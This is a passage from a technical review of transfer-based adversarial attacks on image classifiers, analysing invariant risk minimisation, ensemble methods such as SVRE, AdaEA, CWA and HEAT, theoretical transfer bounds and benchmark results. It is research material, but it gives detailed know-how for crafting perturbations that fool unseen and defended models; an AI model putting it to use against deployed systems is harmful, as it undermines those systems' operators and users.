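Only c differs between environments, so both sides of the equation must be zero. With b = 0, the solutions are the invariant rule and the rule that always outputs 0. But a = 0.625 also makes the right side zero for every c, and b = ±0.331 then makes the left side zero. Minimising the IRMv1 objective gives 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂, because this rule has a lower training loss than the invariant rule. Adding environments with β below about 0.29 would not change this result.

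| Rule | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Loss at β = 20% | Loss at β = 25% | Loss at β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692, 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8, 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very heavy penalty | 0.625, 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Equal derivatives | 0.625, 0.275 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The paper prints 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but the rule it reports gives 0.30. All four rules give the same yes-or-no answers because X₁ always has the larger weight. They differ only in confidence. When colour becomes misleading, IRMv1 does worse than ERM. With neural networks trained on the matching version of Coloured MNIST, the two methods did about equally badly.

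The last row comes from requiring the derivatives to be equal across environments instead of zero. This is the closest counterpart to Medusa's gradient-variance penalty, and it is also worse than ERM. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, tested the same relaxation in a similar example with one invariant and one spurious feature. From every starting point they tried, the optimiser ended at a rule that used the spurious feature.

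They also explain how IRMv1 is weaker than exact IRM. Exact IRM requires the average label among inputs that receive the output o to equal the same fixed function of o in every environment. IRMv1 replaces this with a single condition on averages over each whole environment. For squared error, the average of oY must equal the average of o², where Y is the label. Both averages can change with the environment, so two environments can each satisfy the condition even if their average labels differ for the same output.

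Two repairs work in this example. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) combines IRMv1 with V-REx, which makes the losses equal across environments. Equal losses require b = 0 or a = 1.25, which rules out the false solution at a = 0.625. Huh and Baidya instead require the average output for each label to be the same in every environment. Their practical version compares the average of the output times the label, which here is 0.8a + cb and stays constant only if b = 0. For linear predictors in general, they prove that this removes every spurious feature if the environments are sufficiently varied and outnumber the spurious features.

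The two-input counterexample applies directly only to penalties that test one number per source, such as the dummy-scale penalty on surrogates. Its algebra does not cover Medusa, which compares hundreds of gradient entries. But Medusa still has the general problem, because surrogates can have equal embedding gradients while responding to different pixels.

In an attack, the correct label is fixed, so Huh and Baidya's repair amounts to requiring equal scores on all surrogates. Imposing this condition in the linear example recovered the shared step with three surrogates but not with two. The repair removes the flaw in IRMv1 but still requires many surrogates, and real surrogates' scores may also be on different scales.

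### Would exact IRM be enough?

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that an exact solution to IRM's two-level problem can have the lowest possible worst-case risk. They assume that some of the inputs, X₁, determine the label's probabilities in the same way everywhere, and that the possible environments include every distribution with this property. The proof then needs four conditions:

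- Any representation that is invariant over the training environments is invariant over all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- For squared error, the label's probability density is continuous. For cross-entropy, more than one label is possible at every value of X₁.

The first condition assumes that the training environments are varied enough, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM fails when they are not. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open what would guarantee enough variety in their setting. For an attacker, the condition would mean that every target model shares whatever the surrogates have in common, which the attacker does not know. The requirement of more than one possible label has no clear counterpart in attacks, because a fixed model always gives the same response to the same image. The theorem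 also assumes an exact solution, so it does not cover IRMv1.

Exact IRM can still select a poor predictor when the possible environments are more limited. In another example from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, two inputs are each invariant on their own, but no invariant predictor can use both. The first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second gives 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second input, which has a higher loss than the first wherever θ is positive. This is consistent with Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem because the second input would not remain invariant across the much wider set of environments they assume.

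Models could likewise share several weaknesses, some more severe than others. An attack that used only shared weaknesses would still rely most on the one that worked best on the surrogates, and that weakness might be less severe in the target.

The same paper examines when an invariance seen in training extends to new environments. Suppose the inputs take finitely many values and a single setting, such as β, controls the environment. If the probabilities are analytic functions of that setting (a strong form of smoothness), two different environments almost always suffice for exact IRM, but if they are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. No obvious setting of this kind turns a convolutional network into a transformer, so the guarantee does not cover the transfers that attackers find hardest.

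Requiring exact agreement across environments also makes IRM fragile. The linear form of IRM recovers the invariant rule when shape has the wrong sign 25% of the time in each of three training environments. If the rates are instead 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and colour changes by similarly small amounts, only the rule that always outputs 0 satisfies the constraint. Sampling error easily produces differences of this size.

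A surrogate's loss on one picture has no sampling error, but Katzir and Elovici found that the surrogate's random initial weights affect which perturbations transfer. Strictly requiring surrogates to agree could therefore rule out weaknesses that the models share. This is a reason to prefer a soft penalty, such as the one Medusa uses.

### Environments that are too alike

Low training loss can make the IRMv1 penalty small whatever features a predictor uses. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove this for any loss that is never negative and whose slope changes at a rate of at most M. If the slope is g, a downhill step of length |g|/M lowers the loss by at least g²/(2M). The loss cannot fall below zero, so the penalty, g², is at most 2M times the current loss.

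When the training environments are similar, a spurious feature may predict well in all of them. The loss is then low, which forces the penalty to be low too, so IRMv1 does not exclude the feature. This argument is weaker when labels are noisy, because the noise keeps the loss well above zero.

The bound applies directly to attacks, where the loss usually can get close to zero. For K surrogates with attack losses L_k and gradients g_k, and with M again limiting how fast the gradients change,

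$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert g_k - \bar g\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert g_k\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2M}{K}\sum_k L_k$$

A gradient-variance penalty on any smooth, non-negative attack loss therefore shrinks as the attack fools its surrogate models, not only one on the softmax loss that Medusa uses.

Yoshida and Slavakis also varied the similarity of the environments directly. Their artificial data had five invariant and five spurious inputs, and two training environments that differed only in noise level. The table gives the mean squared error in the weights on the invariant inputs. A predictor that ignored every input would have an error of 1.

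| Noise levels in training | IRMv1 | Extrapolated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 |

IRMv1 did worse as the environments became more alike, although its results in the first row varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Slavakis's fix, the extrapolated penalty, gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty, to imitate environments more extreme than those available. It helped in every row, but with the most similar environments its error was still about as large as that of a predictor that ignored its inputs.

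Surrogates that share an architecture or training data cause a similar problem. If surrogate B had the weights (1, 3, −0.9), it would agree almost perfectly with A, and comparing the two could not reveal that the target gives the second value a weight of the opposite sign. Most of Medusa's candidate surrogates share a type of image encoder, so they are probably less varied than one would expect from their number.

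### Which kind of shift is a change of model?

*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways environments can differ. In a correlation shift, the same spurious features appear but their link to the label changes, as with the colours in Coloured MNIST. In a diversity shift, new features appear, as when a network trained on cartoons has to classify sketches. The paper cites an earlier benchmark, OoD-Bench, in which methods that did well on one kind of shift tended to do poorly on the other. IRM has succeeded mostly on correlation shifts.

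A change of model looks more like a correlation shift if the features are patterns of pixels. Every model receives the same picture, but the same pattern can affect their scores differently. In the linear example, raising the second value raises surrogate A's score and lowers the target's.

The change from surrogates to target looks more like a diversity shift if the features are those the models compute internally, because a new architecture may respond to patterns that all the surrogates ignore. This harms an attacker less than a reversed effect does. If a fourth input value mattered only to the target, the surrogates' gradients would be zero there, so the attack would miss a chance to influence the target but would not push it the wrong way.

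The comparison with correlation shift is encouraging for IRM-style attacks, but it is only an analogy. Both definitions describe how features and labels are distributed in data, and a single image attacked on a few models has no such distribution.

Xin and colleagues also prove a connection between IRM and adversarial perturbations, but for defence. They train a predictor against one perturbation per environment, added to every picture in it, and show that the IRMv1 penalty is a reweighted and squared form of the penalty this training implies. They aim to make predictors ignore backgrounds, and their proof does not cover whether a perturbation transfers between models.

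### Small gains on photographs

The practical case against IRM began with DomainBed, a benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that compared methods under the same tuning procedure. According to Xin and colleagues, neither IRM nor the related methods beat ERM overall. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined seven variants on seven datasets. Yoshida and Slavakis published a further comparison in 2025.

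| Dataset | Comparison | ERM | IRM or IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Xin and colleagues | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| NICO, objects in varied settings | Xin and colleagues | 72.1% | 73.3% |
| CelebA, faces | Zhang and colleagues | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| PACS, pictures in four styles | Xin and colleagues | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| PACS | Zhang and colleagues | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| PACS | Yoshida and Slavakis | 76.7% | 75.5% |
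| VLCS, photographs from four collections | Zhang and colleagues | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| VLCS | Yoshida and Slavakis | 57.7% | 58.4% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | Xin and colleagues | 42.6% | 42.0% |

The papers used different procedures, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. Outside Coloured MNIST, IRM scored within 1.2 points of ERM, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST depends on tuning, since it disappeared on DomainBed's version when the settings were chosen on the training environments. The higher scores in the table probably come from choosing settings with data from the test environment.

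Zhang and colleagues found that some apparent differences between IRM variants came from how researchers trained and tested them. Earlier researchers using Coloured MNIST computed each update from all 50,000 training examples. With batches of about 1,000, the average accuracy of the seven variants rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and the gap between the best and the worst fell from 2.5 points to 1.1.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the test environment. IRM-Game, a variant that averages one classifier per environment, beat both Fishr and IRMv1 when 90% of the digits had the wrong colour, but lost to both when fewer than 40% did. IRMv1 performed best of the three on average over 19 test environments.

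Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair, BLOC-IRM, which fits a classifier to each environment, averages the classifiers, and penalises the gradients that remain at the average. It beat ERM by about 0.4 points on both PACS and VLCS in their tests, but fell behind ERM by 5.4 points on PACS and 6.5 on VLCS in Yoshida and Slavakis's tests. None of the variants in the latter comparison, including the one Yoshida and Slavakis proposed, beat ERM's 76.7% on PACS.

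These findings are about image classifiers, so they do not predict how much a penalty will help an attack, but the problems with testing do carry over. A plain ensemble attack should get as much tuning as the penalised one. The choice of target can also reverse the ranking, much as the choice of test environment did here, so a convincing comparison needs several targets that were not used to choose the settings.

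## How does it compare with other ways of making surrogates agree?

Several attacks on image classifiers were designed to reconcile differences between surrogates before Medusa used the idea of IRM. They compare gradients with respect to the pixels, so they avoid the arbitrary coordinates that affect Medusa's penalty. But most do not penalise gradient variance, and some do not reward agreement at all.

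### SVRE: less noise, same objective

Xiong and colleagues based SVRE on a technique for training predictors on large datasets. Each outer step computes the average gradient ḡ(x) over all surrogates at the current picture x. An inner loop then explores from x, for 16 steps when there are four surrogates. Each inner step picks one surrogate k at random, computes its gradient at the exploratory picture x̃, and subtracts the amount by which that surrogate's gradient differed from the average at x:

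$$\tilde g = \nabla L_k(\tilde x) - \big(\nabla L_k(x) - \bar g(x)\big)$$

The inner gradients accumulate, and their running sum then updates the real picture.

SVRE reduces the variance that comes from using one surrogate at a time. The terms in brackets cancel when averaged over the random choice of k, leaving the average gradient at x̃. SVRE therefore still follows the average loss and does not penalise disagreement between the surrogates. In the three-model example, each surrogate's gradient is the same at every point, so every corrected gradient equals the average and SVRE takes the step (−1, −1, −1), which fails on the target.

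The inner loop may help for a different reason. At ε = 16/255, each inner step can change a pixel value by 1.6, so 16 steps can cover the whole budget. This lets SVRE collect gradients from widely spaced points, which favours directions that work over a large region. With these settings, it needs nine times as many gradients as plain averaging. Extra iterations alone do not explain its gain, because plain averaging with momentum got worse when Xiong and colleagues gave it the same number of gradients. They did not test an inner loop without the correction.

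### AdaEA: new weights and a filter

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, introduced AdaEA, which gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients also work on the others. It takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient and measures the loss on every surrogate. If L_k(i) is surrogate k's loss after a step along surrogate i's gradient, the score of surrogate i is

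$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{L_k(i)}{L_k(k)}$$

A softmax turns the scores into weights. At the paper's setting of β = 10, a surrogate whose average ratio is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

AdaEA also filters the combined gradient. At each pixel, a surrogate's gradient is a vector with three entries, one per colour. AdaEA averages the cosine similarity of these vectors over all pairs of surrogates and sets the combined gradient to zero where the average is −0.3 or lower. This is a looser version of the AND-mask. Applied with one number per position, it also gives the shared step (−1, 0, 0) in the three-model example.

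The filter affects fewer pixels when there are more surrogates. The squared length of the sum of K unit vectors with average pairwise cosine c is K + K(K − 1)c, which cannot be negative, so four surrogates cannot have an average cosine below −1/3. If their gradients pointed in unrelated directions, only about 3.5% of pixels would have an average as low as −0.3. Yet in the original tests with four surrogates, the filter alone raised average success from 27.3% to 42.4%. This may be because conflicts are much more common than chance would suggest, or because the code compares each surrogate with the others separately, as one of the published formulas implies, which would affect about 19% of pixels per surrogate.

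Neither part of AdaEA penalises gradient variance. The filter comes closer because it responds to conflicting directions, but it only blocks changes to certain pixels and does not optimise δ to reduce the conflicts.

### The Common Weakness Attack: flatness and direction

The Common Weakness Attack (CWA), from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, aims for both flatness, meaning that the attack still works when the picture changes slightly, and agreement between the surrogates' gradients, measured by their cosine similarity. For flatness, it uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a method borrowed from training that moves to a nearby point where the attack is weaker and computes the improving step from there. CWA replaces that step with one that also encourages the gradients to point the same way.

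Of the attacks compared here, CWA comes closest to a gradient-variance penalty. If we rescale every surrogate's gradient to length 1, the variance of the gradients is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert u_k - \bar u\rVert^2 = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)(1 - c)$$

where u_k is the rescaled gradient, ū is the average of the u_k, and c is the average cosine over all pairs. Raising the average cosine is therefore the same as lowering this variance, without the fading or the arbitrary coordinates of Medusa's penalty. However, CWA always combines this aim with flatness, so its overall success rate cannot show which of the two is responsible.

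### HEAT: directions from a matrix of gradients

HEAT, the attack in *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, uses singular value decomposition to find directions that the surrogates' gradients share. It stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix. The decomposition finds the direction along which the gradients have the largest total squared component, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures how large the gradients' combined component along it is. HEAT keeps enough directions to reach 70% of the sum of the singular values, adds them up, weighted by those values, and takes a trial step along the result.

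Squaring hides whether the gradients agree. In the three-model example, the surrogates' gradients are (1, 3, −1) and (1, −1, 3), and their components along the leading direction, (0, 1, −1), are exactly opposite. The singular values are 4 for this direction and about 2.4 for the second, (1, 1, 1), so the 70% rule keeps both. The weighted sum of the two directions is a multiple of surrogate A's own gradient.

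Even that result depends on an arbitrary choice, because a direction and its opposite are equally valid in the decomposition. Reversing one of the two directions gives surrogate B's gradient, and reversing the other gives the opposite of B's gradient. The published formulas include no rule for choosing the signs. When the gradients are almost orthogonal, as in real networks, the "shared" directions are close to the longest individual gradients.

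HEAT then measures new gradients at the trial point and combines them with weights. One weight closely resembles AdaEA's score. Another depends on the inverse of the average cosine similarity between a surrogate's gradient and the others, so it favours gradients that differ from the rest. The paper, however, describes it as favouring similar ones. If the average cosine falls slightly below zero, the formula gives a negative value.

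The rule that combines these quantities is also odd, because it gives a high weight to a surrogate with low entropy, and entropy is low for very small shares as well as very large ones. With the temperature set to 1, a surrogate with 5% of both the loss and the alignment gets 2.3 times the weight of one with 25% of each. HEAT uses agreement to choose a trial point and disagreement to set weights, so it isn't a gradient-variance penalty in another form.

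HEAT's ablation on CIFAR-10 starts from plain averaging, which succeeded on 13.0% of attempts against unseen models. Adding the trial step along the combined direction raised this to 31.7%, the weight based on transfer between surrogates raised it to 36.7%, the loss term to 39.1%, and the alignment term to 40.3%. The trial step accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, and alignment for about one percentage point. The ablation does not test a trial step along the plain average, which might have helped as much because it would also measure the gradients further along the attack.

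The baselines make the total gain hard to interpret. On ImageNet, at ε = 8/255, HEAT scored 44.1% and plain averaging 18.4%. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 46.4% for plain averaging with the same four surrogates, budget and list of targets. Their attack took more and larger steps, which could explain the difference, but their result still shows that plain averaging can do much better than HEAT's comparison suggests. On CIFAR-10, the SVRE scores in the HEAT paper were probably copied, because they match those in the AdaEA paper to two decimals on all eight targets even though the two papers describe different iteration counts and step sizes.

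### Was HEAT the first to use domain generalisation?

HEAT's paper claims to be the first to bring domain generalisation into the making of adversarial examples, which is too broad a claim. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2023) explicitly borrowed that field's idea of using data from several domains. Its attack computes gradients on copies of the picture in different styles, so that δ does not depend on one style.

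*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) had also described "domain-invariant adversaries". A network trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images generated perturbations that fooled classifiers of ordinary photographs up to about 99% of the time. Its domains were collections of pictures, as in most work on domain generalisation.

Neither attack contradicts the paper's narrower claim about *ensemble* attacks, because neither treats surrogates as domains. But treating them as domains was a small step, since the comparison between surrogates and training data was already familiar and much of HEAT's weighting resembles AdaEA's.

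### Results under the same conditions

Wang and colleagues tested most of these methods under the same conditions in their 2026 benchmark. Every attack was untargeted, used ten steps and had a budget of ε = 16/255. The ensembles all used the same four convolutional surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). The published averages include the surrogates, so the table below gives separate averages for the unseen transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and the five defended models.

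| Attack | Surrogates | Four transformers | Five defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | four | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| SVRE | four | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| AdaEA | four | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| SMER, learned weights | four | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| CWA | four | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| MBA, many sampled variants | four, plus variants | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Momentum only | ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| GNP, small gradients | ResNet-50 | 30.1% | 33.6% |
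| PGN, flatness | ResNet-50 | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF, flatness | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| STM, style transfer | ResNet-50 | 71.9% | 59.3% |
| BFA, loss on internal features | ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 52.3% |

With the same four surrogates, SVRE, AdaEA and SMER all score within a point of plain averaging on the transformers. With 1,000 pictures, a single score near 50% has a margin of about three points either way, so these differences could easily be chance. CWA is clearly worse. In Wang and colleagues' overall averages, AdaEA leads plain averaging by only 0.3 points and the other three methods score below it. They nevertheless conclude that methods with adaptive weights or regularised gradients outperform plain ensembles, citing these four.

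CWA's result is still not a fair test of gradient agreement. CWA fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, on only 87.1% of pictures, compared with 99.4% for plain averaging. An attack that had found a weakness common to all four surrogates should have done better on ResNet-50. The ten steps or other settings may not have suited CWA. The comparison does not include HEAT.

Results for the same methods differ widely across earlier comparisons. The next table shows how many points each method gained over plain averaging on models outside the ensemble, with momentum used throughout. The rows from before 2025 are included only to show how the estimates have changed.

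| Test | SVRE | AdaEA | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 2021, ImageNet | +9.5 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023, CIFAR-10 | −14.0 | +17.7 | – |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, ImageNet | +7.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026, ImageNet | −0.8 | +0.4 | −9.0 |

SVRE and AdaEA each did best in their inventors' own tests, perhaps partly because of tuning. For example, Chen and colleagues ran SVRE with an inner loop of 4 steps, although Xiong and colleagues had found that about 16 worked best.

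The choice of surrogates probably matters more for AdaEA and HEAT. Their main tests used two convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates, and the targets included larger versions of those transformers. With these surrogates, HEAT raised average success on three transformers from 10.0% to 47.0%, but with three convolutional surrogates the increase was only from 6.5% to 10.2%. AdaEA showed the same pattern in 2023, gaining about 27 points with the mixed ensemble and 3 with the convolutional one.

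This suggests that both methods mostly correct an imbalance within the ensemble. When convolutional networks dominate a plain average, reweighting can restore the influence of the transformers, and δ then transfers to similar transformers. Wang and colleagues used only convolutional surrogates, so there was no imbalance of this kind to correct. An attacker with a mixed ensemble could still benefit, but a large gain there doesn't show that a method can find weaknesses shared with a kind of model that isn't in the ensemble.

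### More surrogates

Yang and colleagues kept the averaging but changed which models it covers. Their selective ensemble attack draws a few models at random from a larger pool at every step, so the compute per step stays the same. They used a pool of 20 convolutional networks and eight targets, with momentum and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Surrogates | Gradients per step | All eight targets | ViT-Base | Swin-Base |
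|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same four throughout | 4 | 72.6% | 54.7% | 52.0% |
| four drawn from 20 at each step | 4 | 88.4% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| all 20 at each step | 20 | 93.2% | 85.5% | 87.4% |

The selective attack took 5.9 minutes for 1,000 pictures. SVRE, with four surrogates, took 36.8 minutes and scored 79.8%, and AdaEA took 88.7 minutes and scored 73.8%. The selective attack used similar or less computation, but it had access to 16 more models, so the methods did not have equal information.

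Drawing a subset of the surrogates at each step did no better than using all of them. With four surrogates of different designs, drawing three at each step scored 78.1% and using all four scored 78.5%. Keeping the same three throughout scored 73.2%, so the gain over a fixed set of three comes from involving the fourth model at some point in the attack.

Going from four to 20 surrogates raised success by about 31 points on ViT-Base and 35 on Swin-Base. This is surprising, because every surrogate was convolutional and transformers have a quite different design. Much of the failure on transformers therefore came from having too few surrogates. Success rose more slowly as the pool grew from 20 to 40.

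Using more varied surrogates also helped. Four surrogates from one family of networks scored between 65.6% and 76.5%, depending on the family, while four from different families scored 78.5%. Yang and colleagues treat low similarity between the surrogates' gradients as a sign of useful diversity. This doesn't conflict with CWA and Medusa, because the attacker wants surrogates that usually disagree and a δ on which they agree anyway. IRM likewise needs varied environments.

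### Is it agreement, flatness or the loss?

Yang and colleagues also found that the pixel gradients of four surrogates had an average cosine similarity of 0.0055, so they were almost orthogonal. A penalty on the variance of these gradients would therefore act at first mostly as a penalty on their length, and would push δ towards regions where the loss is flat.

The average gradient of the same three surrogates also changed greatly between successive steps, where Yang and colleagues report a cosine of only 0.0023. So the surrogates' gradients differed from one another at one picture about as much as their average differed between two nearby pictures. A penalty computed at a single point would mostly respond to these local details, which could explain why attacks that average over many nearby points do so well.

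Wang and colleagues' results for single surrogates support this reading. GNP, which only penalises gradient length, improved on momentum by about 7 points on the transformers. PGN also samples around the picture, with 20 samples per step in Yang and colleagues' version, and gained about 45 points. MEF, which searches for flat regions in a similar way, scored 81.6% with ResNet-50 alone, well above plain averaging over four surrogates. These attacks used only one surrogate, so agreement between surrogates cannot explain the gains. However, the comparison fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients, so part of the advantage may come from extra computation.

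Seeking flatness and adding surrogates can partly substitute for each other. In Yang and colleagues' tests, PGN, which seeks flatness, scored 92.9% with four fixed surrogates, almost as much as momentum scored with all 20. Drawing four surrogates from the pool of 20, instead of using a fixed four, added only 3.0 points for PGN, compared with 15.8 for momentum.

Changing the loss can matter just as much. BFA reduces the influence of internal features that seem specific to the surrogate, and it reached 73.5% on the transformers with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. Medusa's large lead over older attacks probably also comes more from its targeted loss than from its penalty.

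CWA is the only one of these methods that directly rewards aligned gradients, and its results vary too much with the set-up to show whether agreement helps. Reweighting a fixed set of convolutional surrogates has added little in recent tests, while flatness, more surrogates and a different loss have each added 15 points or more in at least one test. If an IRM-style penalty improves an attack, flatness could therefore be the cause rather than agreement. Medusa's gain of eight points is small enough to make that a serious alternative explanation.

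### The missing experiment

No published test appears to compare an IRM-style penalty with AdaEA, CWA, HEAT or selective ensembles. Medusa's comparison with SVRE cannot substitute for such a test, because the two attacks used different losses. A useful test would use the same loss, surrogates, budget ε and amount of computation for every method.

Giving each method equal computation would change the comparison considerably. Medusa's penalty adds little computation, because a short formula gives the gradient with respect to an embedding, and the attack then needs only one backward pass through each surrogate, as plain averaging does. A penalty on pixel gradients requires differentiating through the whole network twice. With the number of gradients that SVRE computes per outer step at its published settings, plain averaging could cover nine times as many surrogates.

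The baseline should therefore use its computation in whatever way improves it most, including adding surrogates or sampling more points around the picture. Testing a penalty on gradient length alone would also help separate the effect of agreement from that of flatness. Running every comparison with only convolutional surrogates, and again with a mixed ensemble, would show whether a gain extends to unfamiliar designs or only shifts performance among familiar ones. Image classifiers would be a sensible starting point because the pretrained surrogates, the rival attacks and a set of 1,000 test pictures are already public.

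## When do unseen models share a weakness that surrogates can reveal?

IRM can find an invariant rule only if one exists. In the cows and camels example, the animal's shape predicts its name equally well in every country. The counterpart for an attack is a weakness that the target shares with the surrogates. If they share none, no penalty on the surrogates can produce transfer.

### A bound on the loss against unseen models

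*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* puts this premise into a formula. Let R_S(δ) be the average attack loss of δ over the population of models that the surrogates come from, and let R_T(δ) be its average over the models the attacker might face. A lower loss means a stronger attack. Then

$$R_T(\delta) = R_S(\delta) + \big(R_T(\delta) - R_S(\delta)\big)$$

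The attacker can measure neither part, because they have only K surrogates. If R̂_S is the average loss on those K, the paper proves that, with high probability,

$$R_T(\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert e\rVert \le \rho} \hat R_S(\delta + e) \;+\; G_K \;+\; \frac{1}{c_1} D \;+\; c_2\, r$$

The first term is the highest surrogate loss within a distance ρ of δ. It equals the loss at δ plus the sharpness, which is the most the loss can rise within that distance. The generalisation term G_K accounts for the K surrogates being only a sample. D is the discrepancy between the surrogate and target populations, r is an upper limit on R_S(δ), and c₁ and c₂ are constants that must satisfy a joint condition.

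In the simplest version, for losses between 0 and 1, the last term disappears, c₁ can be 1, and

$$D = \max_{\delta' :\; R_S(\delta') \le r} \big| R_T(\delta') - R_S(\delta') \big|$$

D is the largest difference in average loss between the models under any perturbation that works on the surrogates. Other differences between the models do not affect D.

| Term | What lowers it | Can a penalty on δ lower it? |
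|---|---|---|
| Loss on the surrogates | the ordinary attack | no, it competes with this aim |
| Sharpness | a δ in a flatter region | yes, if it shrinks the gradients |
| Generalisation term G_K | more surrogates | no |
| Discrepancy D | surrogates more like the targets | no |

D depends on the two populations of models and on the worst perturbation in the set, not on the δ the attacker chooses, so a penalty on δ cannot lower it. Among perturbations that work on the surrogates, the penalty might still favour one whose own gap between R_T and R_S is small, but the bound does not account for this.

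The three-model example shows how much this can matter. If we use the score itself as the loss and leave out sharpness and G_K, the step (−1, −1, −1) produces the largest gap between the target's score and the surrogates' average, which is 5.

| Step | Surrogate average | D | Bound for the target | Actual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1) | −3 | 5 | +2 | +2 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | 5 | +4 | −1 |

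An attacker who minimised the bound would choose the step that fails, because the bound is exact for that step but five too high for the step that works.

The generalisation term is also very large for images. If ρ equals the perturbation budget and the image has d pixel values, G_K is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \,\log 2}{4\,(K-1)}}$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image and four surrogates, this is about 93, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 26,000 surrogates. The bound therefore shows which factors affect transfer, but it cannot be used to predict how often an attack will succeed.

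### Which models share weaknesses?

Another version of D uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It shows the cost of leaving out a kind of model. Suppose some perturbation has one loss on all transformers and a different loss on all other models. If transformers make up a share p of the targets and a share q of the surrogates, then

$$D \;\ge\; p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

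With p = 50%, the right-hand side is 0.51 when 10% of the surrogates are transformers and 1.61 when 1% are. It grows without limit as q approaches 0, so including a few surrogates of the missing kind is much better than including none.

The experiments in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* agree with this. They sort models into four types, according to whether the design is convolutional or transformer-like and whether training included adversarial examples. The paper's attack, DRAP, uses 40 saved versions of each of five networks, which makes 200 surrogates. At ε = 4/255, removing half the surrogates of one type made little difference. Removing all of them lowered success on unseen models of that type:

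| Type removed | Success with all four types | Success without that type |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Transformer-like, ordinary training | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| Transformer-like, adversarial training | 20.2% | 16.6% |

In the first row, DRAP fooled ordinary convolutional networks nearly half the time without using any as surrogates. This shows a shared weakness, but a limited one, because leaving out those surrogates lowered the success rate by 32.5 points. The last two rows are harder to interpret because even the weakest attack in the same tests scored 14.6% and 11.9% on these two types of network. Many of those successes are probably images the networks would have misclassified without an attack.

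Training mattered more than architecture in determining whether models shared a weakness. Among models trained the same way, removing one architecture from the surrogates usually weakened the attack on the other architecture. Removing the ordinarily trained surrogates had little effect on success against adversarially trained models, and vice versa. An attacker with only ordinarily trained surrogates would therefore learn little about an adversarially trained target.

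Averaging over surrogates can also fail to exploit a weakness they share with unseen models. In targeted attacks at ε = 16/255, the momentum attack averaged over five networks, two of them adversarially trained, but never produced the chosen label on unseen adversarially trained models. AdaEA, which reweights the surrogates and filters their gradients, used the same five networks and succeeded on 13.3% of attempts against the convolutional models and 11.4% against the transformer-like ones. DRAP, with 200 surrogates, reached at most 13.4% and 11.4%. For these targets, AdaEA's method of combining surrogates made up for having far fewer of them.

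Flatness is the one term in the bound that a penalty on δ could lower, but it contributed less than the choice of surrogates. Without it, DRAP's average success over all 31 targets fell from 46.1% to 43.6%. The drop was largest on transformer-like models with ordinary training, from 42.6% to 36.3%.

### Similar gradients and smooth losses

D compares whole populations of models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) relates transfer between a single surrogate and a single target to two measurable properties. The first is gradient similarity, S, which is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients with respect to the picture. The second is smoothness, which is how slowly a model's gradient changes as the picture changes. The paper measures smoothness by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, so a smaller σ means a smoother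 model.

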